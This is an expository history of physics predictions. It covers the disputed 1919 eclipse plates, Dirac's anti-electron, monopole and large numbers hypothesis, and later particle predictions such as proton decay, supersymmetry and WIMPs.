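Crommelin and Davidson developed some of the astrographic plates in Brazil and found that the star images were streaky and out of focus. The focus had been good two nights before the eclipse, and it was good again in July, though nobody had adjusted the telescope. They attributed the change to the sun heating the mirror. At Greenwich, Davidson and his colleague Herbert Furner measured the stars' positions in only one direction because the images were poor. Individual plates gave deflections from zero to 1.28 arcseconds.

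The astronomers also couldn't tell whether the heat had changed the telescope's magnification or merely blurred the images. Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) reproduces the calculation from the official report, which combined the 16 plates into one equation, in turns of the measuring screw:

deflection = 0.0435 − 0.243 × change of scale

The change of scale estimated from the plates was 0.082, which gives a deflection of 0.0236 turns, or 0.93 arcseconds at the sun's edge. This is closer to Newton's prediction than to Einstein's. But if the heat had only blurred the images, the change of scale was just 0.020, from the atmosphere and the earth's motion. The deflection is then 0.0386 turns, or 1.52 arcseconds, which is closer to Einstein's prediction.

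Dyson chose to rely on the four-inch plates. The note recording the decision in the Greenwich data sheets appears to be in his handwriting, and Eddington's handwriting appears nowhere in them. Eddington was working on his own plates in Cambridge and learned of the four-inch result from a letter. He replied on 3 October that he was glad "not only because of theory", but also because he could not reconcile his Principe plates with the smaller deflection.

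Dyson had little reason to favour Einstein. He had thought the theory "too good to be true", and in 1920 he told an American colleague that the result was "contrary to my expectations".

In his first draft of the report, Dyson averaged the two Sobral results and got 1.83 arcseconds, which he noted was very close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected that it was "arbitrary to combine a result which definitely disagrees with a result which agrees" to get better agreement. The average was closer to Einstein's value than the four-inch result was, so someone determined to make the data fit would hardly have rejected it.

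### The charge of bias

Earman and Glymour argued in 1980 that the results were much less clear than the announcement suggested. They put the standard deviation of the Sobral astrographic results at 0.48 arcseconds, about the same as Principe's. Since the Sobral plates also showed more stars and had slightly better images, Earman and Glymour saw no decisive reason to keep the Principe result and discard the Sobral astrographic one. If astronomers kept all three sets of results, the best estimate would have to lie between the Newtonian value and Einstein's.

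They also accused Dyson and Eddington of falsely limiting the possible outcomes to three: no deflection, the Newtonian value or Einstein's. Given those options, a result of 1.98 had to count for Einstein, although a different theory might have fitted it better. Eddington liked to tell a story in which Cottingham asked what would happen if they found twice Einstein's deflection, and Dyson replied that "Eddington will go mad, and you will have to come home alone".

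Eddington was so sure of general relativity that, left to himself, he would not have planned the expeditions, and he later admitted that he was "not altogether unbiased". As a Quaker and a pacifist, he also hoped that a British test of a German scientist's theory would help reconcile the two countries' scientists.

Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch brought the charge to a much wider audience in *The Golem* (1993), a popular book about how science works. They used the case to argue that no single experiment can settle a dispute between theories, and their argument did not depend on Eddington having faked anything. John Waller's *Fabulous Science* (2002) drew on their account and was harsher. One online reviewer of Waller's book dropped the qualifications and wrote that the images had proved nothing "except that Eddington was a dab hand at faking results".

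### The replies

Kennefick used evidence about Dyson to answer the accusation that Eddington threw out the plates. He made this case in 2007 and 2009, and again in a 2019 book, *No Shadow of a Doubt*. The philosopher Samuel Schindler wrote in 2013 that Kennefick's arguments were "simply ineffective" against Earman and Glymour's critique.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found a mistake in Earman and Glymour's critique. Earman and Glymour's figure of 0.48 for the Sobral astrographic telescope measures the scatter among results from individual plates, but their figure for Principe is the uncertainty of the final result, including errors that affect every plate in the same way. The scatter for Principe was only 0.22, so the two sets were not alike. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also combined all three sets, using the standard deviation that Earman and Glymour had claimed for the astrographic result, and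 got 1.82 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 0.16. This is slightly above Einstein's value and almost six standard deviations from the Newtonian one.

If the errors in the astrographic plates had been purely random, averaging 18 results (Greenwich measured two plates twice) would have reduced the uncertainty to 0.48 ÷ √18, or about 0.11 arcseconds. The average of all three telescopes would then be about 1.2 arcseconds, between the two predictions, as Earman and Glymour guessed. But the two Sobral telescopes would also disagree by about five standard deviations, so at least one must have had a systematic error, which averaging doesn't remove. Eddington made much the same point to Dyson in October 1919. The best reason to distrust the astrographic telescope is that it had lost focus, which the observers noticed before anyone had calculated a deflection.

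### Measuring the plates again

In 1978, ahead of the centenary of Einstein's birth, the Royal Greenwich Observatory measured most of the Sobral plates again. The Principe plates have not survived. E. D. Clements used a modern measuring machine, which gave star positions in both directions, and Geoffrey Harvey analysed the data with software by Andrew Murray. Harvey published the results in 1979:

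| Sobral telescope | 1919 result (arcseconds) | 1979 result (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Astrographic | 0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |
| Both combined | | 1.87 ± 0.13 |

The new astrographic result is very close to Dyson's alternative of 1.52. Kennefick concedes that the agreement could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the heat blurred the images without changing their scale. The astrographic result is still weak on its own, at two standard deviations from the Newtonian value. The 1979 team also knew the right answer, although Murray gave a technical reason for the change, saying that the measurements in the second direction helped to separate the scale from the deflection.

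Earman and Glymour did not mention the re-measurement in 1980, and by 2009 Kennefick could find only one later account that did, apart from a letter by Murray and Patrick Wayman. That account, Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* (1988), reported the opposite of what the re-measurement had found. Hawking wrote that later examination of the photographs had shown errors "as great as the effect they were trying to measure". Murray and Wayman's letter correcting him appeared in an astronomy journal, which had far fewer readers than his book.

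### How much of the charge survives

The evidence doesn't support the accusation of fraud. Dyson, a sceptic, decided to discard the plates for a reason the observers had recorded at the time. The official report also described the discarded plates and gave both 0.93 and 1.52 arcseconds.

Earman and Glymour had a stronger case about Principe. Campbell wrote in 1923 that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear", because Eddington gave weight to his own few poor images while the better ones from Sobral got almost none. Eddington had already defended this choice in the official report of 1920, arguing that the temperature on Principe had barely changed, so he could trust the scale from his check plates. *Not Only Because of Theory* accepts that his enthusiasm may have led him to use plates that another astronomer would have discarded. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also got 1.61,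 so his arithmetic was sound. Leaving Principe out would hardly change the overall result.

The complaint about the three outcomes is partly fair. The official report, Dyson, Eddington and Davidson's *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (1920), does introduce them with the words "Apart from possible surprises", and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that no other prediction had strong theoretical support at the time. The measurements ruled out zero and made 0.87 very unlikely, but they could not distinguish 1.75 from, say, 1.9 or 2.0. Dyson went further when he announced that light bends "in accordance with Einstein's law of gravitation".

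Expectation may have distorted other measurements more than those of the eclipse. General relativity also predicts that the sun's gravity shifts its light slightly towards the red. Earman and Glymour report that nobody claimed to have found a shift of the predicted size before 1919, but several researchers did within a year of the eclipse announcement. Astronomers did not measure the effect unambiguously until the 1960s.

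### Two selective stories

Eddington's own accounts were selective. According to Earman and Glymour, his books on relativity gave the results as 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds and never mentioned the Sobral astrographic plates. Popular versions also tend to omit Einstein's smaller 1911 prediction and the expeditions that failed. A history column published by the American Physical Society claims that after 1919 "Each new result was better than the last", but later eclipse measurements were often too high and not much more precise.

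Writers who tell the story as a fraud restore the inconvenient 0.93 that the account they are correcting left out. But they omit the lost focus and the alternative figure of 1.52, which explain why Dyson set the 0.93 aside, as well as his doubts about relativity. They also make Eddington responsible for a decision made at Greenwich.

The triumphant version is still closer to the truth, because the 1919 measurements did favour Einstein. But it makes the prediction look safer than it was. Einstein had doubled his predicted deflection after bad weather prevented a test of the earlier value, and the main telescope at Sobral had failed. A reader who knows only that Einstein predicted 1.75 arcseconds and the measurements agreed will overestimate how easily such a prediction can be tested.

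### Later tests

Dyson wanted another measurement before he considered the question settled. The British expedition to the eclipse of September 1922 failed because of bad weather, but Campbell's team from Lick photographed the eclipse successfully in Australia. They had learned from their long struggle with the 1918 plates, and their results agreed well with Einstein's value. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody report that Dyson accepted only then that no hidden systematic error had spoiled the 1919 result. Curtis wrote to a colleague, "I'm a heretic," and remained unconvinced, though he allowed that there might be a deflection.

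Later eclipses added little precision. *Not Only Because of Theory* cites a 1969 book by the physicist Dennis Sciama, who counted fewer than 30 total eclipses between 1919 and 1966, with a total of about two hours of observing time. Astronomers had published results for only six. Sciama suspected that the results would have varied more if the observers had not known what they were supposed to find. The last professional expedition to attempt the measurement, from the University of Texas in 1973, got 1.66 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 0.19, no more precise than the 1919 result from the four-inch telescope.

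Radio astronomers ended the dependence on eclipses in the 1970s by measuring the apparent positions of quasars, very distant sources of radio waves, as the sun passed in front of them. The sun is relatively faint at radio wavelengths, so astronomers could repeat the test without waiting for an eclipse and a clear sky. Their measurements were far more precise than any from an eclipse, and they confirmed Einstein's 1915 value for the bending of light.

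## Dirac's anti-electron and magnetic monopole

In May 1931 the Cambridge theorist Paul Dirac submitted *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field* (Dirac, 1931), which proposed two kinds of particle nobody had seen. One was the anti-electron, now called the positron, which experimenters detected the following year. The other was the magnetic monopole, an isolated north or south magnetic pole, which physicists are still looking for. Dirac wrote that a theorist should first extend the mathematics of the existing theory and then "try to interpret the new mathematical features in terms of physical entities", and he presented both particles as results of this method.

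### Negative energies and holes

The anti-electron came out of the equation for the electron that Dirac had published in 1928. In relativity, the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies:

E² = m²c⁴ + p²c²

Relativity gives the square of a particle's energy, so the energy itself can be positive or negative. Before quantum mechanics, physicists could discard the negative energies, because a particle's energy changed smoothly and could never cross the gap between the two. In quantum mechanics an electron can jump across the gap. Half the solutions of Dirac's equation had negative energy. Cretu (2019), in *Diagnosing Disagreements*, relates that Dirac at first rejected them because they referred to an electron with the wrong charge. But Oskar Klein and Yoshio Nishina derived a successful formula for the scattering of light by electrons from the equation, and it needed the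 negative energies as well as the positive ones.

Dirac then proposed that electrons fill almost all the negative-energy states. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle allows only one electron in each state, so ordinary electrons can't fall into the filled ones. Nobody would notice a uniformly full set of states, but an empty state, or "hole", would behave like a particle with positive charge. The proton was the only positive particle then known, and Dirac concluded that holes were protons.

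The holes could not be protons. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron. Igor Tamm, Robert Oppenheimer and Dirac also calculated how often an electron would meet a hole and annihilate with it, and found that ordinary matter would not last if protons were holes. Oppenheimer suggested instead that all the negative-energy states are full, which leaves no holes.

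In the 1931 paper Dirac accepted this and concluded that a hole, "if there were one, would be a new kind of particle", with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Nobody had seen one because it would soon meet an electron and disappear. Two gamma rays, each with an energy of at least half a million electronvolts, could create an electron and an anti-electron together, but the intensity of the available gamma rays was much too low. Dirac added that there would presumably be anti-protons too. Physicists detected the antiproton in 1955, according to the encyclopedia article *Dirac, Paul*, so by a strict count the paper predicted three particles and was right about two.

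### Anderson's accident

Carl Anderson, at the California Institute of Technology, was photographing cosmic rays in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle. A magnetic field bends positive and negative particles in opposite directions, but a positive particle moving up leaves the same curve as a negative one moving down, so Anderson needed to know which way each particle had travelled. He could tell from a lead plate across the chamber, because a particle loses energy in the lead and curves more tightly afterwards. His best-known photograph, reproduced in the German thesis *Entwicklung eines Gasmoderators für Positronen* (2016), shows a positron of 63 million electronvolts entering a 6 mm plate from below. A particle as heavy as a proton could not have left this track.

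Dirac's theory played no part in Anderson's discovery of the positron. *Supersymmetry* (2015) quotes Anderson's later statement that the discovery "was wholly accidental" and not, as authors often claimed, a consequence of the prediction. The record from the time supports his recollection. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) notes that Anderson showed no awareness of the theory in his first two papers on the particle, and Cretu finds that few people, if any, connected his results with it. Anderson thought that anyone who had taken the theory seriously "could have discovered the positron in a single afternoon", because it explained how to make positrons from gamma rays. He suspected that the theory's negative energies and other strange features had put people off.

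The accidental discovery of the positron doesn't weaken Dirac's prediction, because he had stated the particle's mass and charge in print before anyone observed it. An observer who isn't looking for a particle also can't be accused of seeing what he hoped to see. De Boisbaudran likewise discovered gallium independently of Mendeleev's prediction. But the accident is evidence against the idea that theory led experimenters to the positron, the way Le Verrier's letter led Galle to Neptune.

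In 1933 Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini published more photographs and tentatively linked them to Dirac's holes. Blackett recalled that until then "nobody took Dirac's theory seriously". Niels Bohr still dismissed the tracks as "pathological photographs", and that April he wrote to Klein that he doubted both the particle and the theory. Pauli told Dirac in May that he would not believe in holes even if the anti-electron existed. Physicists generally accepted the particle at the Solvay Conference later that year. Cretu argues that Bohr and Pauli had reasons beyond stubbornness. Bohr was mainly interested in the atomic nucleus, where he was prepared to give up the conservation of energy, and the positron didn't help him there. Pauli also had a point, since later quantum field theory describes positrons without the sea of negative-energy electrons that Dirac used to predict them.

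### When quantum mechanics allows a magnetic pole

If you cut a bar magnet in half, each piece has a north and a south pole. James Clerk Maxwell's equations contain electric charges but no magnetic ones. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, notes that Oliver Heaviside included magnetic charges when he rewrote the equations in 1884, then set them to zero because nobody had observed any. Pierre Curie suggested in 1894 that isolated poles could exist. Quantum mechanics seemed to forbid them, because its usual form describes the magnetic field with a potential that works only if there are no isolated poles. Dirac asked whether the theory had to exclude them.

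Dirac's argument concerns the phase of an electron's wave function, which is an angle attached to each point in space. Only differences in phase have physical effects. In a magnetic field, the phase changes around a closed loop by e/ħc times the magnetic flux through the loop, where e is the electron's charge, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light.

In simplified form, imagine a sphere around a pole of strength g, which sends out a total flux of 4πg. Start with a tiny loop at the top of the sphere, widen it, slide it down over the surface and close it up at the bottom. The loop has swept across the whole sphere, so the phase change around it has grown from zero to 4πeg/ħc. But the loop has also shrunk to a point, and going round a point can't make any difference. The two statements agree only if the phase has changed by a whole number of full turns, which leaves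 an angle where it was:

4πeg ÷ ħc = 2πn, and therefore eg = nħc ÷ 2

Here n is any whole number. Quantum mechanics therefore allows isolated poles, provided that their strength is a multiple of ħc/2e.

The condition would also explain why electric charge comes in equal units, which Dirac had set out to understand. If even one monopole exists, every electric charge that can move in its field must be a multiple of ħc/2g. Dirac had also hoped to explain the size of the unit, which physicists express as ħc/e² = 137, and he called it "rather disappointing" that the theory did not determine this number. With the measured value, the weakest possible pole is 68.5 times as strong as the electron's charge. Two opposite poles would attract each other 68.5², or about 4,700, times as strongly as an electron and a proton do. Dirac suggested that this might be why nobody had ever separated the poles.

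Eddington refereed the paper for the Royal Society. The archive's summary of *Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (1931) records his opinion that the new part was unlikely to lead anywhere, though he recommended publishing the paper.

### Looking for monopoles

Dirac's condition fixes a monopole's strength but not its mass, so experimenters know how to recognise one but not what mass to look for. One method uses a superconducting loop, in which a passing monopole would set up a lasting current whose size would depend only on the monopole's strength.

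Blas Cabrera, at Stanford University, ran a four-turn coil 5 cm across for 151 days. On 14 February 1982, the current jumped by the amount expected from one Dirac monopole. His group later built improved detectors with three loops and then eight, but never saw another such jump. Mitsou thinks a mechanical disturbance could have caused the 1982 jump.

There was also a theoretical reason to doubt Cabrera's event. The galaxy's magnetic field would lose energy by accelerating monopoles, so it could not have survived if there were many. The resulting limit, known as the Parker bound, is about 10⁻¹⁵ monopoles per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle), except for extremely heavy ones. If Cabrera's event had been typical, the rate would have been about 600,000 times this limit.

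A two-loop detector at Imperial College London recorded another unusual event in August 1985. The team ruled out mechanical shock, cosmic rays and leftover magnetic flux, and nobody has explained it since. Physicists have explained two other candidates. A track from a 1973 balloon flight probably came from a platinum nucleus breaking up, and a mark found in 2006 in a plastic detector in Bolivia came from a manufacturing defect. Mitsou warns that monopole searches depend on single events like these, which are too rare to study statistically.

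The main limits in her review, published in May 2026, are these:

| Search | What it could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MACRO, underground in Italy | Slow, very heavy monopoles from space | Fewer than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per cm² per second per steradian |
| Pierre Auger Observatory, cosmic-ray detector | Monopoles extremely close to the speed of light | Fewer than 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻¹⁵ in the same units, depending on speed |
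| ATLAS, at the Large Hadron Collider | Poles of one or two Dirac units | None with masses up to 3.7 TeV |
| MoEDAL, at the same collider | Poles of up to ten Dirac units | None with masses up to 4.2 TeV |

The MACRO limit means that less than one such monopole crosses a square metre of ground in several thousand years. A mass of 4.2 TeV is about 4,500 proton masses.

The collider limits are less secure than they look. Monopoles would interact so strongly with light that the usual method for calculating how many a collision should produce fails. Recent theoretical work supports the figures, but Mitsou cautions that further corrections could change them. The limits also rest on the assumption that a monopole is a point. If it has internal structure, the chance of creating one in a proton collision is lower by a factor of about 10²³⁸. Physicists can avoid both problems by looking for monopoles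 created in the intense magnetic fields around colliding lead nuclei. MoEDAL searched for these in a beam pipe taken from another experiment at the collider, and ruled out strongly charged monopoles only up to 80 GeV, or about 85 proton masses.

Grand unified theories, which date from the 1970s, imply monopoles with a mass of around 10¹⁵ proton masses or more, too heavy for any accelerator to make. The early expansion of the universe may also have spread them too thinly for anyone to find. Ninety-five years after Dirac's paper, the monopole has not been confirmed, and no experiment now planned could rule it out.

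### The large numbers hypothesis

Dirac's third proposal, from 1937, began with a numerical coincidence. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) sets out the two numbers involved. One is the ratio of the electrical to the gravitational attraction between a proton and an electron. The other is the age of the universe, t, measured in a unit of time built from the properties of the electron. With modern values they are:

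e² ÷ (G × proton mass × electron mass) ≈ 2 × 10³⁹

t ÷ (e² ÷ (electron mass × c³)) ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁰

Among numbers this large, a factor of about 20 counts as close. Dirac believed that such huge numbers could not be basic constants of nature and must be connected. The second number grows as the universe ages. For the first to grow at the same rate, the gravitational constant G must fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the universe. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, G should now be shrinking by about 7 parts in 100 billion each year.

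Astronomers can test this by bouncing laser pulses off reflectors on the moon, which they have done since 1969. If gravity were weakening, the moon's orbit would widen. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) gives the measured change in G as (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵ per year, which is consistent with zero. Dirac's hypothesis requires a change more than 7,000 times the uncertainty. *NovaMoon* (2026) also cites weaker limits, of about 10⁻¹³ from the motions of the planets and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the Messenger spacecraft, and either would exclude the hypothesis.

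The hypothesis faced problems long before these measurements. One was that stronger gravity in the past would have made the young sun much hotter. In 1961 Robert Dicke also explained the coincidence differently. Observers need heavy elements, which stars take billions of years to make, so anyone who measures the age of the universe will find it comparable with the lifetime of a star. Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, adds that Brandon Carter later derived Dirac's coincidences from the physics of stars without requiring G to change.

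Some physicists were still convinced by Dirac's hypothesis that gravity weakens over time. Pascual Jordan argued that this weakening had made the earth expand and pushed the continents apart. *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015) quotes his 1962 claim that the evidence made the hypothesis "an established fact".

It is debatable whether this counts as a theory-driven prediction. Uzan calls the argument numerological and not a physical theory. In that respect it is more like the Titius–Bode rule than Dirac's equation. But Dirac did predict an effect that nobody had observed, and the prediction was wrong.

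### How sure Dirac was

Dirac sounded more cautious about the anti-electron, which exists, than about the monopole. He had first tried to identify the holes in his theory with protons, and an admirer told him after the anti-electron's discovery that "you yourself dared not cling to it". But his phrase about a hole, "if there were one", is less doubtful than it seems. With every negative-energy state full, there would be no hole until something created one, and he described its properties without hesitation.

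Dirac was bolder about the monopole than about the anti-electron. Since quantum mechanics allowed isolated poles without any change to its formalism, he wrote, "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it". He defended the large numbers hypothesis longest. *Varying Alpha* (2009) describes letters he wrote to George Gamow in 1967, in which he tried to save the hypothesis by supposing that the sun regularly picks up matter on its way round the galaxy, which would cancel the overheating that the hypothesis implied. Of the three proposals, Dirac seemed least committed to the anti-electron, the one that succeeded.

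### How others tell it

Short accounts tend to make the positron story either too neat or too messy. *Who discovered positron annihilation?* (2018) places the holes in the 1928 paper, although in that paper Dirac discarded the solutions that led to them, and says that Anderson's discovery confirmed the theory. The German thesis dates the prediction to 1929, before Dirac had given up the idea that the holes were protons. Two other accounts overcorrect, and the 1931 paper contradicts them both. The lecture notes *A Somewhat Random Walk Through Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2020) claim that Dirac kept trying to identify the particle as a proton until Anderson found it, and *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* calls the positron "only a postdiction".

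Retellings treat Dirac's monopole and large numbers hypothesis differently from his antiparticle. *P. A. M. Dirac, 1902-1984*, a Portuguese obituary in Gazeta de Física (1985), introduces him through his equation and the antiparticle, which it describes as soon confirmed. *Dirac, Paul* gives the monopole its own section, and continuing searches give physicists a reason to mention it. The large numbers hypothesis appears mainly in specialist writing on whether the constants of nature change, where Uzan credits it with opening up a field of research, much as textbooks mention the ether for the experiment it inspired.

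## Particles predicted since the 1960s

Since the 1960s, many particle theorists have followed Dirac's advice to start from the mathematics, and have predicted far more particles than he did. Experimenters have found every particle that the Standard Model required, but none that theorists proposed to go beyond it.

The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. It contains six quarks, the building blocks of protons and neutrons, and six leptons, which include the electron and three neutrinos. It also contains particles that transmit forces (the photon, the gluons, and the W and Z bosons) and the Higgs boson, which belongs to the field that gives the others mass. Theorists put most of it together between 1961 and 1973. Physicists give particle masses in GeV, and a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV.

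### What the Standard Model got right

| Particle | Predicted | Expected mass (GeV) | Found | Measured mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega-minus | 1962 | 1.68 | 1964 | 1.67 |
| Charm quark | 1970 | about 1.5 | 1974 | 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the definition |
| W boson | 1960s | about 80 | 1983 | 80.4 |
| Z boson | 1960s | about 90 | 1983 | 91.2 |
| Top quark | 1973 | 150 to 200 | 1995 | about 173 |
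| Higgs boson | 1964 | below about 160 | 2012 | 125 |

The omega-minus consists of three quarks, so it is not a basic particle, but its discovery helped establish the ideas behind the model. Murray Gell-Mann had sorted short-lived particles into symmetrical families, much as Mendeleev sorted the elements. One family had ten places and nine known members, whose masses clustered around 1.23, 1.385 and 1.53 GeV. Adding another 0.15 GeV gave a predicted mass of 1.68 GeV for the missing member. Physicists at Brookhaven found it in one of about 100,000 photographs.

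Theorists often predicted a particle's existence years before they could predict its mass. The theory of the W and Z bosons, for example, contains an angle θ that only experiment can supply:

W mass = 37.3 GeV ÷ sin θ

Z mass = W mass ÷ cos θ

Neutrino experiments in the 1970s measured sin²θ at about 0.23. With that value, the formulas give 78 and 89 GeV, and quantum corrections add a few GeV to each. The table's range for the top quark also came late, from precise measurements of the Z boson in the early 1990s. Before that, theorists had published many lower figures, some below 30 GeV. Japan built a collider called TRISTAN partly to find the top quark, and in 1984 a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported evidence for one between 30 and 50 GeV. The quark exists, but the lower figures and the reported evidence were wrong.

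The Standard Model's record of six successes out of six also reflects selection, because physicists gave that name to the theory that survived its rivals. In 1972 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a rival theory with no Z boson, and experimenters at CERN saw the effects of the Z the next year. Glashow had introduced a particle like the Z in 1961 and was one of the three theorists who predicted charm in 1970. A list of the Standard Model's predictions includes those two successes but leaves out his failure of 1972.

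### Proton decay

In 1974 Georgi and Glashow proposed that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force, described by a mathematical symmetry called SU(5). Their theory was the simplest of the grand unified theories, which also predict magnetic monopoles. SU(5) puts quarks and leptons in the same families, so a quark can turn into a lepton. A proton should therefore sometimes decay, most often into a positron and a neutral pion, a short-lived particle that turns into two gamma rays.

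By the early 1980s theorists put the lifetime for this decay at about 4.5 × 10²⁹ years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 50 either way. That is far longer than the age of the universe, but it is an average, and a large tank of water contains enough protons for some to decay every year:

decays per year = number of protons ÷ lifetime in years

The Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven experiment (IMB) monitored a tank of water in a salt mine near Cleveland, Ohio. The inner 3,300 tonnes held about 1.1 × 10³³ protons. In the first 80 days, about 540 should have decayed if the lifetime matched the central estimate, or 11 if it was the longest the theory seemed to allow. The team reported in 1983 that it had seen none, and that the lifetime for this decay was at least 6.5 × 10³¹ years. The detector would have missed some decays, but too few to explain the result.

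The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, more than 50,000 times the central estimate. That limit, from *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020), uses data up to May 2018 and appears to be the most recent for this decay. The detector's newer results concern other decays. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) looked for decays that produce two pions and found one candidate of each kind, which ordinary neutrinos can explain. It set limits of 7.2 × 10³³ and 4.5 × 10³³ years, respectively.

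These experiments refuted the simplest SU(5) theory but not proton decay itself. In grand unified theories, the proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of the mass of the particle that causes the decay, so a particle ten times as heavy makes the proton live 10,000 times as long. Theorists can therefore make the predicted lifetime too long for any detector to test by changing the theory slightly. In 1987, IMB and the predecessor of Super-Kamiokande also recorded neutrinos from an exploding star.

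### Why theorists expected superpartners

Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry that gives each known particle a partner with a different spin. No known particle fits as the partner of another, so the partners must be undiscovered particles. They must also be heavier than their known counterparts, or experimenters would have seen them.

The argument that they should not be much heavier concerns the Higgs boson. Its observed mass is the sum of a starting value, which the Standard Model doesn't fix, and quantum corrections, which come mainly from the top quark. Roughly:

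correction to the square of the Higgs mass ≈ M² ÷ 15

Here M is the energy at which new physics changes the calculation. If M is 500 GeV, the correction is about 16,700, close to the square of the measured mass (125² = 15,625), so no precise cancellation is needed. If M is 10,000 GeV, the correction is over 400 times too large, so the starting value must cancel all but one part in 400 of it. If nothing changes until gravity becomes strong, at about 10¹⁹ GeV, the starting value and the correction must cancel to about one part in 10³³. A theory is *natural* if it needs no such coincidence. Superpartners make the Standard Model natural because their corrections have the opposite sign, but only if they are light enough for the remainder to be small.

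Supersymmetry was also attractive because it makes the strengths of three forces meet at a single high energy, and because in many versions the lightest superpartner is stable and could be dark matter. But only naturalness set an upper limit on the superpartners' masses, and that limit made supersymmetry testable at a collider.

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice quantified this limit. If one allows a cancellation of at most one part in ten, the superpartners should weigh no more than a few hundred GeV, and some should weigh much less. CERN's Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) opened the next year with a good chance of finding the lightest ones. It closed in 2000 without finding any, after ruling out charginos (partners of the W and of charged Higgs particles) up to about 103 GeV.

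Physicists then hoped to find superpartners at its successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). According to a magazine article reproduced by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, the simplest supersymmetric theories predicted superpartners about as heavy as the W and Z bosons. Many physicists therefore expected a discovery soon after the LHC started in 2009. "I was shocked when supersymmetric particles were not discovered in the early days," the theorist Michael Peskin told the magazine.

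Searches at the LHC have ruled out gluinos, the partners of gluons, up to about 2,300 GeV and partners of the top quark up to about 1,300 GeV. These limits come mainly from data taken between 2015 and 2018 and apply if the superpartners decay in simple ways. Other superpartners could be much lighter and still have gone undetected. By the rough formula above, a top partner of 1,300 GeV requires a cancellation of one part in seven, but full calculations include a further factor that makes the required cancellation several times finer.

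Supersymmetry made one correct numerical prediction. Its simplest version requires a Higgs boson lighter than about 135 GeV, and the one discovered in 2012 is below that limit. But the original limit was the mass of the Z, 91 GeV, and theorists raised it in 1991, when they realised how much a heavy top quark would add to the Higgs boson's mass. Before 2012, measurements interpreted with the Standard Model alone also pointed to a light Higgs boson.

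### Cognac and chocolate

Several theorists bet on supersymmetry, and the bets record what they expected at the time. In 2000 a group of physicists in Copenhagen wagered on whether anyone would detect a superpartner within ten years. The LHC started late, so in 2011 the winners agreed to extend the deadline to 16 June 2016. The Niels Bohr International Academy, which hosted the settlement, noted that everyone could change sides then, but few did. One of the doubters told Symmetry magazine for *The Supersymmetric bet*, "Funnily enough, many people still did sign yes."

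No superpartner appeared. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that the 20 people who had signed "Yes" in 2011 each owed a bottle of good cognac, to be shared among the 24 who had signed "No". Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate on the winning side, had objected that supersymmetry would itself need an explanation. Stephen Hawking told the meeting that he would have voted "No" too, but by then the outcome was known.

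Frank Wilczek, another Nobel laureate, made a larger bet. According to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016), he bet $1,000 in 2009 that the LHC would detect a superpartner by July 2015, and conceded after a one-year extension. He had won an earlier bet on the Higgs boson. He also bet 100 chocolate Nobel medals on a superpartner by 2019, but later told Gizmodo, "The window of opportunity is closing pretty rapidly", and he lost that bet too.

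### Dark-matter particles

The lightest superpartner would be an example of a weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, which has been a favourite explanation of dark matter since the 1980s. The case for WIMPs begins with a calculation about the early universe. When the universe was hot enough, collisions created WIMPs as fast as pairs of them annihilated. As it cooled, collisions no longer had the energy to create them, and annihilation reduced their number. Then the universe expanded so much that the remaining WIMPs hardly ever met, and their number stayed fixed. The more readily they annihilate, the fewer are left:

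share of the universe's energy ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁷ ÷ annihilation rate

The annihilation rate is the average of the particles' cross-section (the target area each presents to the other) times their relative speed. Dark matter makes up 27% of the universe's energy, so the rate should be about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶ cubic centimetres per second. A particle that interacts through the weak force and has a mass of a few hundred to a thousand GeV would annihilate at about this rate. Nobody had designed the calculation to give this result, and physicists called the coincidence the "WIMP miracle". It was more persuasive because they already expected new particles with similar masses, on the basis of naturalness.

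The calculation determines how often WIMPs annihilate one another, but not how often they hit ordinary atoms, and most detectors are designed to record those hits. If dark matter consisted of 40 GeV particles, every litre of space around us would contain about seven of them. The most sensitive detectors use a tank of liquid xenon deep underground. A WIMP that struck a xenon nucleus would produce a flash of light and free some electrons, which would cause a second flash when they reached the gas above the liquid. The relative brightness of the two flashes distinguishes a struck nucleus from most ordinary radioactivity.

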